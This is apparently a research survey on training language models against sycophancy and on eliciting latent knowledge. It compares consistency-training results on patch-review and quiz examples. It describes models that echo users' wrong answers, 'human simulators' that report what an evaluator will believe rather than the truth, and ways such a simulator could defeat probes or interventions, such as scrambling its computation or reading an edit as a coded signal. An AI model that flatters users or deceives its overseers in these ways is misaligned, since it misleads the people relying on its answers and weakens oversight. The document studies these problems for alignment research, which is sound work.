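BCT trains the model on text that it wrote without seeing the opinion. In use, the model has to continue from what it writes after seeing the opinion, and that may go wrong in the first sentence. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user insists on the wrong answer to a question about inflation and saving. After BCT, Qwen3-8B still reached the user's answer through a series of plausible sentences.

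Their *on-policy* method lets the model respond to the prompt with the opinion and then corrects that response. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same response but sees the prompt without the opinion. For each word or part of a word, training uses the difference

δ = ln(probability with the opinion) − ln(probability in the frozen copy without it).

Suppose the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 when the engineer's comment is in its prompt, and the frozen copy gives that word a probability of 0.2. Then δ = ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, and training makes the word less likely. The average of δ over the model's responses is zero only if the two distributions match.

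Han and colleagues trained three open models on about 14,000 pairs and tested them on 6,000 others. On average, the untrained models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. BCT reduced this to 11.2% and on-policy training to 8.1%. Some of these answers are mistakes that the model would have made without any suggestion. On-policy training removed 76–85% of the increase that the suggestion caused, depending on the model, and BCT removed 36–72%.

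On-policy training also kept gpt-oss-20b within about seven points of its original scores on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, whereas BCT lowered those scores by 15 to 35 points. On-policy training takes more compute because the model has to write new responses throughout. Han and colleagues did not compare it with methods outside consistency training.

After on-policy training, each of the three models gave the same answer with and without the opinion in more than 88% of pairs. That is well short of exact invariance, although some of the remaining changes may come from random sampling.

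### Consistency with a bad answer

Consistency training assumes that the answer a model gives when the prompt contains no comment is worth keeping. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the same methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't supply knowledge the original model lacks.

This is a serious limitation if the model is already a human simulator. Suppose it reads the test report, predicts that the engineer will approve the patch, and therefore approves it. BCT saves that approval as the training target. If the engineer then writes "this looks broken", training teaches the model to approve anyway. The trained model ignores her stated opinion but still bases its answer on a prediction of her belief.

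In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied BCT, ACT and other variants to models that were already sycophantic, and the training made them more so. The increase was statistically significant for ACT. This account of the experiment comes from Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. The result shows that enforcing consistency can strengthen the fault it was supposed to remove, but not how common it is for models to be sycophantic before the training.

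### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues tested their models only with users who suggested wrong answers. A model can do perfectly on such tests by ignoring users altogether. To find out whether consistency training teaches models which suggestions to follow, Gupta and colleagues trained two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Besides BCT and ACT, they used two others:

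- *Attention consistency training* (AttCT) makes the model's attention heads look at the question in the same way with and without the suggestion.
- *Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) samples 128 answers with the suggestion and 128 without it, and rewards the model for giving the suggested option equally often in both.

RMCT comes closest to the equal-probability definition of counterfactual fairness. If the model picks the suggested option 80% of the time with the suggestion and 30% of the time without it, each answer that picks that option gets a reward of −0.1, and every other answer gets +0.4. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates become equal.

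All four methods made the models less likely to adopt wrong suggestions. Before this training, Gemma adopted a wrong suggestion on 49% of the questions it could answer correctly without the suggestion, and training reduced this to between 9% and 26%. For Llama, the figure fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%. RMCT worked best on both models. The methods had less effect on kinds of misleading prompt that did not appear in training, such as worked examples with wrong answers, and BCT did not help Llama with these at all.

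Gupta and colleagues tested selectivity on questions that the model answered wrongly on its own. They suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one, and recorded how often the model adopted the suggestion before and after training.

| Model and method | Right suggestion, before | Right, after | Wrong suggestion, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% | 6% | 57% | 5% |
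| Gemma, ACT | 66% | 9% | 58% | 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% | 11% | 56% | 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% | 24% | 57% | 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% | 18% | 57% | 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% | 21% | 56% | 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% | 5% | 56% | 5% |

Training reduced the influence of right suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. For example, BCT cut the share of these questions on which Gemma adopted a suggested right answer from 62% to 6%.

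Gupta and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it deserves a little less weight than their registered predictions, about half of which failed. But they did predict that every method would make both models follow correct suggestions less often, and this happened in every training run. It also fits the results of Ma and colleagues, whose models became worse at correcting their own mistakes after training to resist unsupported objections. Gupta and colleagues also cite Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two much larger reasoning models toward a target equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

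This result occurs because a model that ignores the suggestion achieves the lowest possible loss under all four methods. Even when the suggestion was right, BCT often trained the model against it, because the target was the model's own answer. For Gemma, this happened on 144 of the 239 training questions with a right suggestion, and for Llama, on 114.

### When ignoring the user costs accuracy

Ignoring suggestions was reasonable on this training data because only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions (20%) were right, slightly worse than random guessing among four options. The engineer in the patch example is right 80% of the time, but a model trained for consistency on such data treats her comments as uninformed guesses.

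We can use the results to estimate when the training pays. Llama answers about 55% of the questions correctly without help. Averaged over the different places in the prompt where a suggestion can appear, ACT reduced its adoption of wrong suggestions by 18.6 points on questions it could answer, and its adoption of right suggestions by 24.7 points on questions it couldn't. If suggestions are right with probability r on both kinds of question, the change in accuracy is roughly

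0.55 × (1 − r) × 18.6 − 0.45 × r × 24.7 points.

The training leaves accuracy unchanged when r, the rate at which users are right, is about 48%. If users guess at random among four options, so that r is 25%, the training raises accuracy by about five points. If they are right 80% of the time, it lowers accuracy by about seven. These figures are rough, partly because real users are probably more reliable on easy questions, which the model can also answer. Still, a company should know how often its engineers are right before it trains a model to disregard their beliefs.

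A model that answers 95% of questions correctly gains little from correct suggestions, so ignoring suggestions improves its accuracy for a wider range of users than it would for a weaker model. Its stated probabilities still become less accurate, because it can't grow more confident when the engineer agrees with it.

### The suggestion can still get through

Gupta and colleagues placed every training suggestion before the question. When they moved the suggestion, the methods lost much of their protective effect. The table gives the share of harmful influence that each method removed for suggestions at the very start and very end of the prompt.

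| Method | Gemma, start | Gemma, end | Llama, start | Llama, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95% | 18% | 72% | −21% |
| ACT | 92% | 9% | 93% | 7% |
| AttCT | 91% | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| RMCT | 92% | 38% | 97% | 62% |

The −21% means Llama followed wrong suggestions at the end of the prompt more often after BCT than before. RMCT's 38% for Gemma is misleading because the model had started to answer D on about half of questions, and a model that always answers D seems to resist every suggestion of A, B or C. Correcting for this lowers the figure to 10%.

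This could matter a lot for the patch review, because an engineer who pastes the code first and then adds "looks fine to me" puts her comment where the training worked least. Varying the suggestion's position during training made BCT effective at the end of the prompt on both models. But on Llama it halved the protection at the start, and correct suggestions still lost their influence.

The models also kept an internal causal path from the stated belief to the answer. In both models, a few attention heads carry the suggestion before any consistency training. When Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values without the suggestion, they corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. ACT and AttCT mostly changed earlier layers, which seem to pass less of the suggestion on to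 these heads. The strength of the causal path depended on details such as where the suggestion appeared.

Later training can increase the influence of suggestions on a model's answers again. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, every model, including the originals, followed wrong suggestions more often. The results don't clearly show that the effect of consistency training wears off once the increase in the original models is taken into account.

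### Targets that allow for testimony

One could instead train the model to move toward a suggestion by the right amount. Gupta and colleagues tried this with a variant they call Bayes-BCT, which takes the model's probabilities without the suggestion and updates them as if the user were right with probability r. For a question with K options, it multiplies the probability of the suggested option by r and that of each other option by (1 − r)/(K − 1). It then rescales the results to sum to one and samples the training target from them. With r = 0.8 and two options, the suggestion multiplies the odds of the suggested option by 4, the weight the engineer's opinion deserves. With four options, it multiplies them by 12.

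On Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced the adoption of right suggestions by 38 points and of wrong ones by 30. Bayes-BCT with r = 0.8 reduced them by 28 and 19 points, so the model still adopted more suggestions of both kinds, but it became no better at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones.

Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure, since they wanted the harmful influence to fall at least twice as much as the helpful one. For testimony, that standard is too strict. Someone who weighs an engineer's opinion correctly gives it the same weight whether it is right or wrong, because she doesn't know which. She follows right opinions more often only because her own evidence tends to agree with them. A better test of Bayes-BCT would be whether a suggestion changed the model's odds by the intended factor.

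They also tried a variant that used the true answers to set the training targets. It kept the model's own answer if it was right, replaced a wrong answer with the right one if the suggestion was right, and dropped the remaining questions. On questions that Gemma got wrong without a suggestion, it adopted right suggestions 21% of the time, down from 61%, and wrong ones 11% of the time, down from 58%. The preference for right suggestions was clearer than before, but both kinds had lost most of their effect, and the result fell well short of the planned standard.

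### Data in which the opinion predicts nothing

The remaining approach changes the training examples rather than the loss. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tune on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth. As Irpan and colleagues point out, Wei and colleagues use the correct answers from existing benchmarks as targets, whereas consistency training trains the model to repeat its own answer even when that answer is wrong.

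For the patches, a company could collect 1,000 whose correctness it has established, add "looks fine to me" or "this looks broken" to each at random, and train on the true verdicts. The weight that a comment deserves, in log-odds, is

ln [P(comment | patch is correct) / P(comment | patch is faulty)].

For random comments this is ln 1 = 0, so the model with the lowest loss ignores them. The company could also choose comments that are right 80% of the time. The model with the lowest loss would then give "Looks fine to me" a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, which is correct for the engineer. Unlike a penalty or a consistency loss, this method can teach the model either to ignore her opinion or to use it as evidence, depending on the comments the company chooses. But a model trained on a single rate would give every engineer the same weight, so the examples should also include the speaker's identity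 and past reliability.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) applies a similar principle using reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues report that the suggestions used in training are correct half the time, that training rewards the model for answering correctly either way, and that the trained models still perform well when the suggestion is correct. How informative these suggestions are depends on the number of options. For a yes-or-no question, a suggestion that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip. With four options, it triples the odds of the suggested answer against any one of the others. So a model that kept some trust in these suggestions could be responding correctly to the data.

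Other work suggests that models can learn to accept good advice and resist bad advice if training includes both. Gupta and colleagues cite Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion, while preference training could teach it when to accept.

All of these methods depend on having true answers as labels. If the company randomises the comments but keeps the engineer's verdicts as labels, the model learns to ignore the comments, but it also learns that patches which pass every test are "correct", including the one that crashes on an input no test covers, because she labelled them that way.

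## When only the labeler can say what is true

The conditional penalty compares patches the engineer trusts with patches she doubts, first among correct patches and then among faulty ones. Often nobody has established which patches are correct, and the company has only her verdicts. The penalty stops working if the developers use her verdicts in place of the true answers.

### Using her verdict as the truth

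Let L be the recorded verdict. If the engineer always records what she believes, L and B are the same variable, so A ⫫ B | L holds for every possible model, including one that copies her comments. She doubts none of the patches labeled "correct", so there are no doubted patches to compare with the ones she believes are correct.

Recording errors give the developers a comparison, but not the one they need. Suppose the labeler clicks the wrong button on a random 1% of patches, so that a few patches she believes are faulty carry the label "correct". Because her slips are unrelated to the code, holding the label fixed does not hold the truth fixed. The gap between the patches she trusts and the patches she doubts is therefore the same within each label as it is overall. The result is twice the marginal penalty, which is harder on accurate models than on useless ones.

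A second engineer's verdict is a better substitute, but still a poor one. Suppose a colleague is also right 80% of the time, and his errors are independent of the first engineer's and the model's. Among the patches he calls correct, 94% of those she trusts are correct, compared with 50% of those she doubts. The model that reports its own evidence therefore approves 85% of the first group and 50% of the second, a 35-point gap where there should be none. Adding reviewers would shrink the gap if their errors were independent, but it would not help with patches that crash on untested inputs if every reviewer overlooks those crashes.

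### What a verified sample would buy

Suppose the company pays for weeks of automated testing to find out whether 1,000 randomly chosen patches are correct. About 500 will be correct, and the engineer will have doubted about 100 of those. If the model approves 90% of the doubted patches and 90% of the other 400, the standard error of the difference is √(0.09/400 + 0.09/100), or about 3.4 percentage points. The sample can therefore reveal a gap of roughly seven points or more, which is enough for a useful audit.

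Extending the result to other patches requires an assumption. Write V = 1 for patches that the company could verify and V = 0 for those it could not. The audit carries over if

P(A | B, Y, V = 1) = P(A | B, Y, V = 0),

which means that, given the truth and her belief, the model treats both kinds of patch alike. Random sampling takes care of patches that are merely expensive to verify. It can't help with patches that nobody knows how to verify, because these never enter the sample. Suppose they make up a tenth of the total, and the model reports its own evidence on the other nine-tenths but predicts the engineer's verdict on these. The penalty will be close to zero on every sample the company could collect. Training could well produce such a model, since her verdicts are the only labels for that tenth.

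The company could also plant bugs in some patches. It would then know that those patches are faulty even if the engineer couldn't find the bugs. But planted bugs may differ from natural ones, and a model might learn to report only the planted kind. The Alignment Research Center raises a similar worry about training in simulations where developers know every answer, because a reporter that translates honestly in a simulation might not do so in the real world. The company could also wait. If a fault takes the service down next month, the company learns the right answer to a question from today, but waiting won't reveal a security hole that no one ever exploits.

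### The missing arrow

Friedl and colleagues analyse this situation with *causal influence diagrams*. These are causal graphs whose nodes are ordinary variables (called chance variables), decisions, and a utility, which is the quantity that training rewards. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides. A variable with such an arrow is *observable* to the agent, and one without it is *latent*. Neptune, for example, was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, which in effect added an arrow.

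In the patch review, the model's answer A is the decision, with arrows from the test report, the model's private evidence and the comment. The utility has arrows from A and from the engineer's belief B, because the model earns a reward when its answer matches her verdict. The true answer Y has no arrow into the utility, because the developers do not observe it.

Friedl and colleagues keep the true causal model of the environment separate from the agent's own model of it, so that they can state honesty exactly. An answer y is honest if

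P*(Y = y | o) ≥ P*(Y = y' | o)

for every alternative y', where o is everything the agent observes and P* is the probability according to its own model. An answer is truthful if y is the actual value of Y. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he follows one of their rare mistakes, his call is honest but false. If he wrongly suspects that they have taken bribes and overrules a correct report, his call is again honest and false, but this time a better model of the world would have prevented the mistake.

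They prove that the two notions coincide for sufficiently capable agents whose observations determine the answer. The notions differ in the running example because the model's evidence is wrong about 10% of patches, which no amount of capability can fix.

### Mistakes that a model can learn

Their first theorem about evaluators applies when the labeler makes *learnable* mistakes. This means that for some observations o in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

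argmax P(B = b | o) ≠ argmax P(Y = y | o).

Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. The reward depends on matching the verdict, so the best policy gives the most probable verdict, and a robustly capable agent follows that policy. An earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt shows that such an agent also has an accurate model of the world, so it gives this answer even though a different one is more probable under its own model.

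The theorem does not apply to every labeler who makes mistakes. The table shows what the earlier figures imply when the model has found signs of a bug. The last row assumes the engineer approves exactly the patches that pass their tests, and that the tests are right 80% of the time, independently of the model's evidence.

| What else the model sees | Most probable truth | Most probable verdict | Learnable mistake? |
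|---|---|---|---|
| "Looks fine to me" | Faulty (69%) | Correct (100%) | Yes |
| Nothing | Faulty (90%) | Faulty (74%) | No |
| A report that the tests passed | Faulty (69%) | Correct (100%) | Yes |

In the middle row, the engineer is wrong about a fifth of patches, but the model can't predict which ones, so it does best by giving its honest verdict. Hiding her comments can therefore protect honesty during training, as long as the model can't predict her mistakes another way, but it often can from a shared test report.

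Even unpredictable mistakes affect a model that states probabilities. In the middle row, training on the labels would teach the model to report a 74% chance that the patch is faulty, when an honest report would be 90%. Friedl and colleagues define honesty for unqualified assertions, so their theorem does not cover this kind of error.

### Perfect feedback during training

The second theorem assumes no labeling errors in training. Suppose the engineer judges every training patch correctly but will misjudge some later ones. A model that aims to give the answer most likely to be true and one that aims to match her verdict then earn the same reward in training. The goals conflict on the patches she misjudges, and a model that learned to match her verdict will do so competently. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the model keeps its capabilities but uses them for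 the wrong goal. They conclude that if a training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

The theorem is weaker than the title *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests. The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The theorem does not establish how likely the strategy is to output the simulator, and it does not cover a method known to favor honest agents. It does show that rewarding right answers cannot create that preference, however accurate the rewards are.

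Christiano and colleagues had already considered whether penalising complexity would favour a direct translator over a human simulator. It might, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how the human reasons, while the translator only has to find where the network represents each human concept. But the human model stays the same size as AI systems improve, whereas translation may become more complicated as the network's representation of the world grows larger and stranger, so the simulator could eventually become the simpler of the two.

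The theorems also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This assumption makes the problem easier, because without it an honest answer may be hard to define. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the answer affects nothing except the reward, which would be false if the company shipped every patch the model approved.

### Why penalties on answers leave the tie

An invariance penalty adds something to the reward, but that may not be enough to escape these results. The following argument is a deduction from the definitions, not a published theorem.

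Let D be the set of all prompts used in training, including any edited copies. Suppose a direct translator d and a human simulator s give each possible answer with the same probability on every prompt in D. Let R be any penalty that developers compute from these answers together with recorded data, such as the engineer's beliefs or even the true answers. Then R(d) = R(s), and so

loss(d) + λR(d) = loss(s) + λR(s)

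for every weight λ. Making the penalty stronger does not help. The argument covers the marginal and conditional penalties, as well as consistency training on the model's outputs.

If D includes prompts on which the two models disagree, a penalty can in principle separate them, but only if it uses the right disagreements. Editing the comment does not expose a simulator that predicts the engineer's verdict from the test report, because such a simulator passes any test of her current belief. The conditional penalty can detect it on patches she misjudges, but only if someone else knows the truth about those patches.

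The argument compares finished models, but training passes through many intermediate ones. A penalty that treats the translator and the simulator equally at the end might still make one of them easier for training to reach. This could help or hurt, and the algebra gives no reason to expect either.

Comparing answers across different patches is more promising, because it can reveal a human simulator without anyone knowing the truth about either patch in advance. Christiano and colleagues describe two nearly identical situations in which someone tampers with the camera, but a human can see the tampering in only one. A human simulator reports the tampering only where the human can see it. Similarly, if two patches contain the same piece of code and a test exercises it in only one, a model that calls the code broken in one patch and sound in the other is probably a human simulator.

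Christiano and colleagues object that a simulator could learn to pass whatever consistency checks a human can apply. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. But they call this argument "very far from watertight", because cheating might take so much computation that answering honestly would be easier.

### Looking for the labeler inside the network

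If answers alone can't show whether a reporter is a human simulator, developers can examine how it computes them. A human simulator must work out what the engineer will think, and this should leave traces in its activations. Some entrants for the Alignment Research Center's prizes proposed training an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalising the reporter whenever the auxiliary model succeeded.

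A simple version of this would also penalise knowing the truth, because the auxiliary model can predict the engineer's verdict 80% of the time from activations that encode only whether the patch is correct. If the activations encode nothing, it can only guess. Penalising only what the activations reveal about the verdict beyond what the truth does would fix this, but it requires knowing the truth. Another solution, which the Center mentions, is to have the auxiliary model predict something that an honest reporter doesn't need to represent, such as how unsure the engineer feels about her verdict.

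Its counterexample is a scrambled simulator. Any program has more complicated versions that behave identically but are very hard to adapt to another purpose, and cryptographers think it plausible that scrambling can hide a program's workings almost completely. A scrambled simulator would give the same answers, but the auxiliary model would learn nothing from its activations. If human simulation is much simpler than direct translation, the scrambled simulator may still be simpler than the direct translator, in which case training would favor it.

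This shows that the penalty offers no guarantee, though it is not evidence that ordinary training scrambles anything. But a penalty on readable traces rewards a network for making them less readable, so an auditor who later searches the same network for a predicted belief should trust a negative result less.

### Stopping before the predicted observation

Another proposal uses the order of the network's computation. In the vault example, the network predicts what happens to the diamond and then what the camera will show. The direct translator needs only the first prediction, while the human simulator also needs the second to judge what a person would conclude from the picture. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, which would give the simulator a larger penalty. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation,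 because otherwise it could read only the raw inputs and redo the network's work itself.

This resembles Level 1 of counterfactual fairness, which allows a predictor to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. An important difference is that the engineer's belief comes after the facts in the world's causal order, but a network can predict her belief before it has worked out the facts.

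Christiano and colleagues base their counterexample on this. A skilled robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has tampered with the camera, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will steal it. The reporter that needs the least computation stops there and answers "safe". In the patch review, a quick look at the tests may show that none of them exercises a certain function. This is enough to predict that the engineer will approve the patch, but finding out whether the function crashes takes much more work.

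Some prize entrants proposed restricting the reporter to a small, fixed set of activations for each question. According to the Alignment Research Center, this fails if the network stores facts in unpredictable places, for instance in a list whose order depends on what it detected first. The reporter then has to select which activations to read, and it can again select those that reveal what a human will believe. Others proposed compressing the network's state until it no longer revealed what the human would see. But the most compact summary may keep only the distinctions a human would draw, including mistaken ones.

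### Changing an answer and checking what follows

Abram Demski won a prize for an idea that supplies the missing label in an unusual way. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a question and an answer that the reporter did not give, such as "the patch is faulty" when it said "correct".
2. Find the smallest change to the network's internal state that makes the reporter give this answer.
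3. Recompute everything that depends on the changed part.
4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether the answers fit together.

With a direct translator, the change in the second step should produce a state that represents a bug. The reporter should then be able to say which input triggers the crash and that the service will fail on that input. With a human simulator, the change has to affect what the engineer would see, perhaps by making a test fail when nothing in the code explains the failure, and the reporter's further answers may not make sense. The checker doesn't need to know whether the real patch is correct, because she has specified the answer for the altered one.

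The checks have to overcome a circularity, because the reporter determines which states count as "faulty." If the reporter is a simulator, the procedure changes the predicted belief rather than the fact, and the person can notice only if the consequences look wrong.

The Center gives two counterexamples. In the first, the reporter uses different parts of the network each time, so there may be no small change that alters one answer cleanly. This is the problem of fat-handed interventions again. In the second, a simulator could monitor one fixed part of the network as a signal and answer as usual while the signal looked normal. If someone altered the signal, the simulator would treat the alteration as a coded message, such as "pretend that this patch is faulty", and give the answers a person would expect in that case. Altering the signal might be a much smaller change than representing a real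 bug, so the second step would select it.

This would happen only if training built a rather strange mechanism, so the proposal seems better in practice than its worst case suggests. Neither side of the argument is based on an experiment.

### Probes on models with known errors

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tests whether a method that learns from verified cases also works where nobody could verify the answers. On each of 12 sets of questions, the researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make mistakes when it named "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

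On Alice's questions, the model's answer matches the truth, so a probe could learn to read either one, just as a model trained on an engineer's correct verdicts could learn either the truth or her belief. The probes mostly learned the truth. This is encouraging because it suggests that training is not always indifferent in the way Theorem 5.2 requires.

The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a true item above a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap different probes recovered on Bob's hard questions. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) trains without labels by searching for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation confident probabilities that sum to one.

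| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with true labels | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All of Alice's and Bob's | 15% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most relevant to the missing label. Both rows use CCS, and in both the researchers used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "true". CCS did much better when it learned from a small set of cases in which the model was known to be truthful than when it learned from all the cases. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on sentiment questions but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions.

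CCS had looked stronger in earlier work. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) put wrongly answered questions at the start of prompts to mislead models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But if the engineer is consistent, predicting her beliefs satisfies the method's requirement just as well as predicting the truth, because the chance that she believes a patch is correct and the chance that she believes it is faulty sum to one.

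A probe can help even if it is less accurate than the engineer, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose it judges 70% of patches correctly and its errors are independent of hers. The two then disagree on 38% of patches, including 70% of the ones she misjudges. Rechecking only the disagreements would give her a chance to correct most of her mistakes.

The researchers also used the quirky models to test anomaly detection, which needs no examples of untruthful answers. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the responses to other questions were. When one of Bob's hard questions was compared with one of Alice's, Bob's scored as more unusual 95% of the time. For the company, a high score would mean that the model was handling a patch in an unfamiliar way, and someone would still have to look for the bug.

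Probing was probably easier in these models than it would be in a model trained only on an engineer's verdicts. Fine-tuning had taught them the correct answers to Alice's questions, including hard ones, so representing the truth helped them answer. A human simulator may never have needed to compute whether a patch was correct, so it may contain no representation of correctness for a probe to detect.

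In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of concealment. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, although the word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They could recover the word by questioning the model and by analysing its activations. This shows that researchers can extract something a model withholds when they can check the answer, but it does not test whether they can distinguish the truth from a labeler's belief about it.

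### Describing a better evaluator

The remaining approach varies the labeler instead of looking inside the network. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, they prompt the model with a description of a better evaluator than any in the data. For the patches, the training prompts might include "the reviewer spent ten minutes" or "the reviewer spent a day", and the prompt after training would include "the reviewer finds every bug".

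This method teaches the model how its answer should depend on the evaluator and then chooses the evaluator, whereas invariance requires the answer not to depend on the evaluator. The method does not try to prevent an evaluation simulator, because a model that correctly simulates someone who is never wrong gives answers as good as a direct translator's.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether the answer was correct. About half of the proposed answers were wrong. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s.

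| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "correct" | The larger of 1 and s | s |
| Model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

In training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt showed it as a level from 33% to 100%. A model that can't see the level earns an average of 1 for accepting a wrong answer, the same as for rejecting one, so it has no incentive to be honest. A model that can see the level earns more by accepting wrong answers when the level is above 67% and rejecting them when it is below. In the final test, the prompt showed a level of 0%, which the model had never encountered.

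Wrong approvals fell to 21.6% after training with the description, compared with 47.9% without it and 47.6% with randomly shuffled descriptions. These rates seem to be shares of all prompts, so the model trained without the description accepted nearly every wrong answer, and the model trained with it accepted somewhat under half. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine training runs. The method worked in six of them, but in the other three the model stayed about as sycophantic as it was originally.

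The experiment is easier than the patch review because half of its training prompts described evaluators with s below 1, who gave more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it. The model could learn honest behaviour from these prompts and only had to continue it at 0%. In the patch review, an engineer who can't see a bug never rewards the model for reporting it, and neither does any colleague who overlooks it.

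In their other experiment, every training example was biased. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political texts written from progressive or conservative viewpoints, described each viewpoint in the prompt, and then asked for an unbiased one. The share of even-handed responses was 64.8%, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training on the same texts. The original model scored 82.0% with the same request for balance, so the method reversed a little under half of the drop caused by ordinary training. The AI model that graded the responses came from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect.

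The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its discussion of the prize entries. In that version, developers label the data with the quality n of the evaluator, train on qualities 1 to N, and then ask for a much higher one. The Center expects the model to learn what actually produced the data for each value of n. For a value that the process could never produce, the model might treat the label as an accident or fall back on an evaluator from its training data. Harris and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remain uncertain about it. They argue that a model will treat a description as accurate to some extent, because the description only has to make the model more confident about some detail of the evaluation that it was otherwise unsure of. Their arithmetic results support this for a number just beyond the training range. "The reviewer finds every bug" is further from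 the training data. If every reviewer in the company's records missed crashes on untested inputs, the model may respond with the verdict of the most careful engineer the company has employed, who would also have approved the patch.
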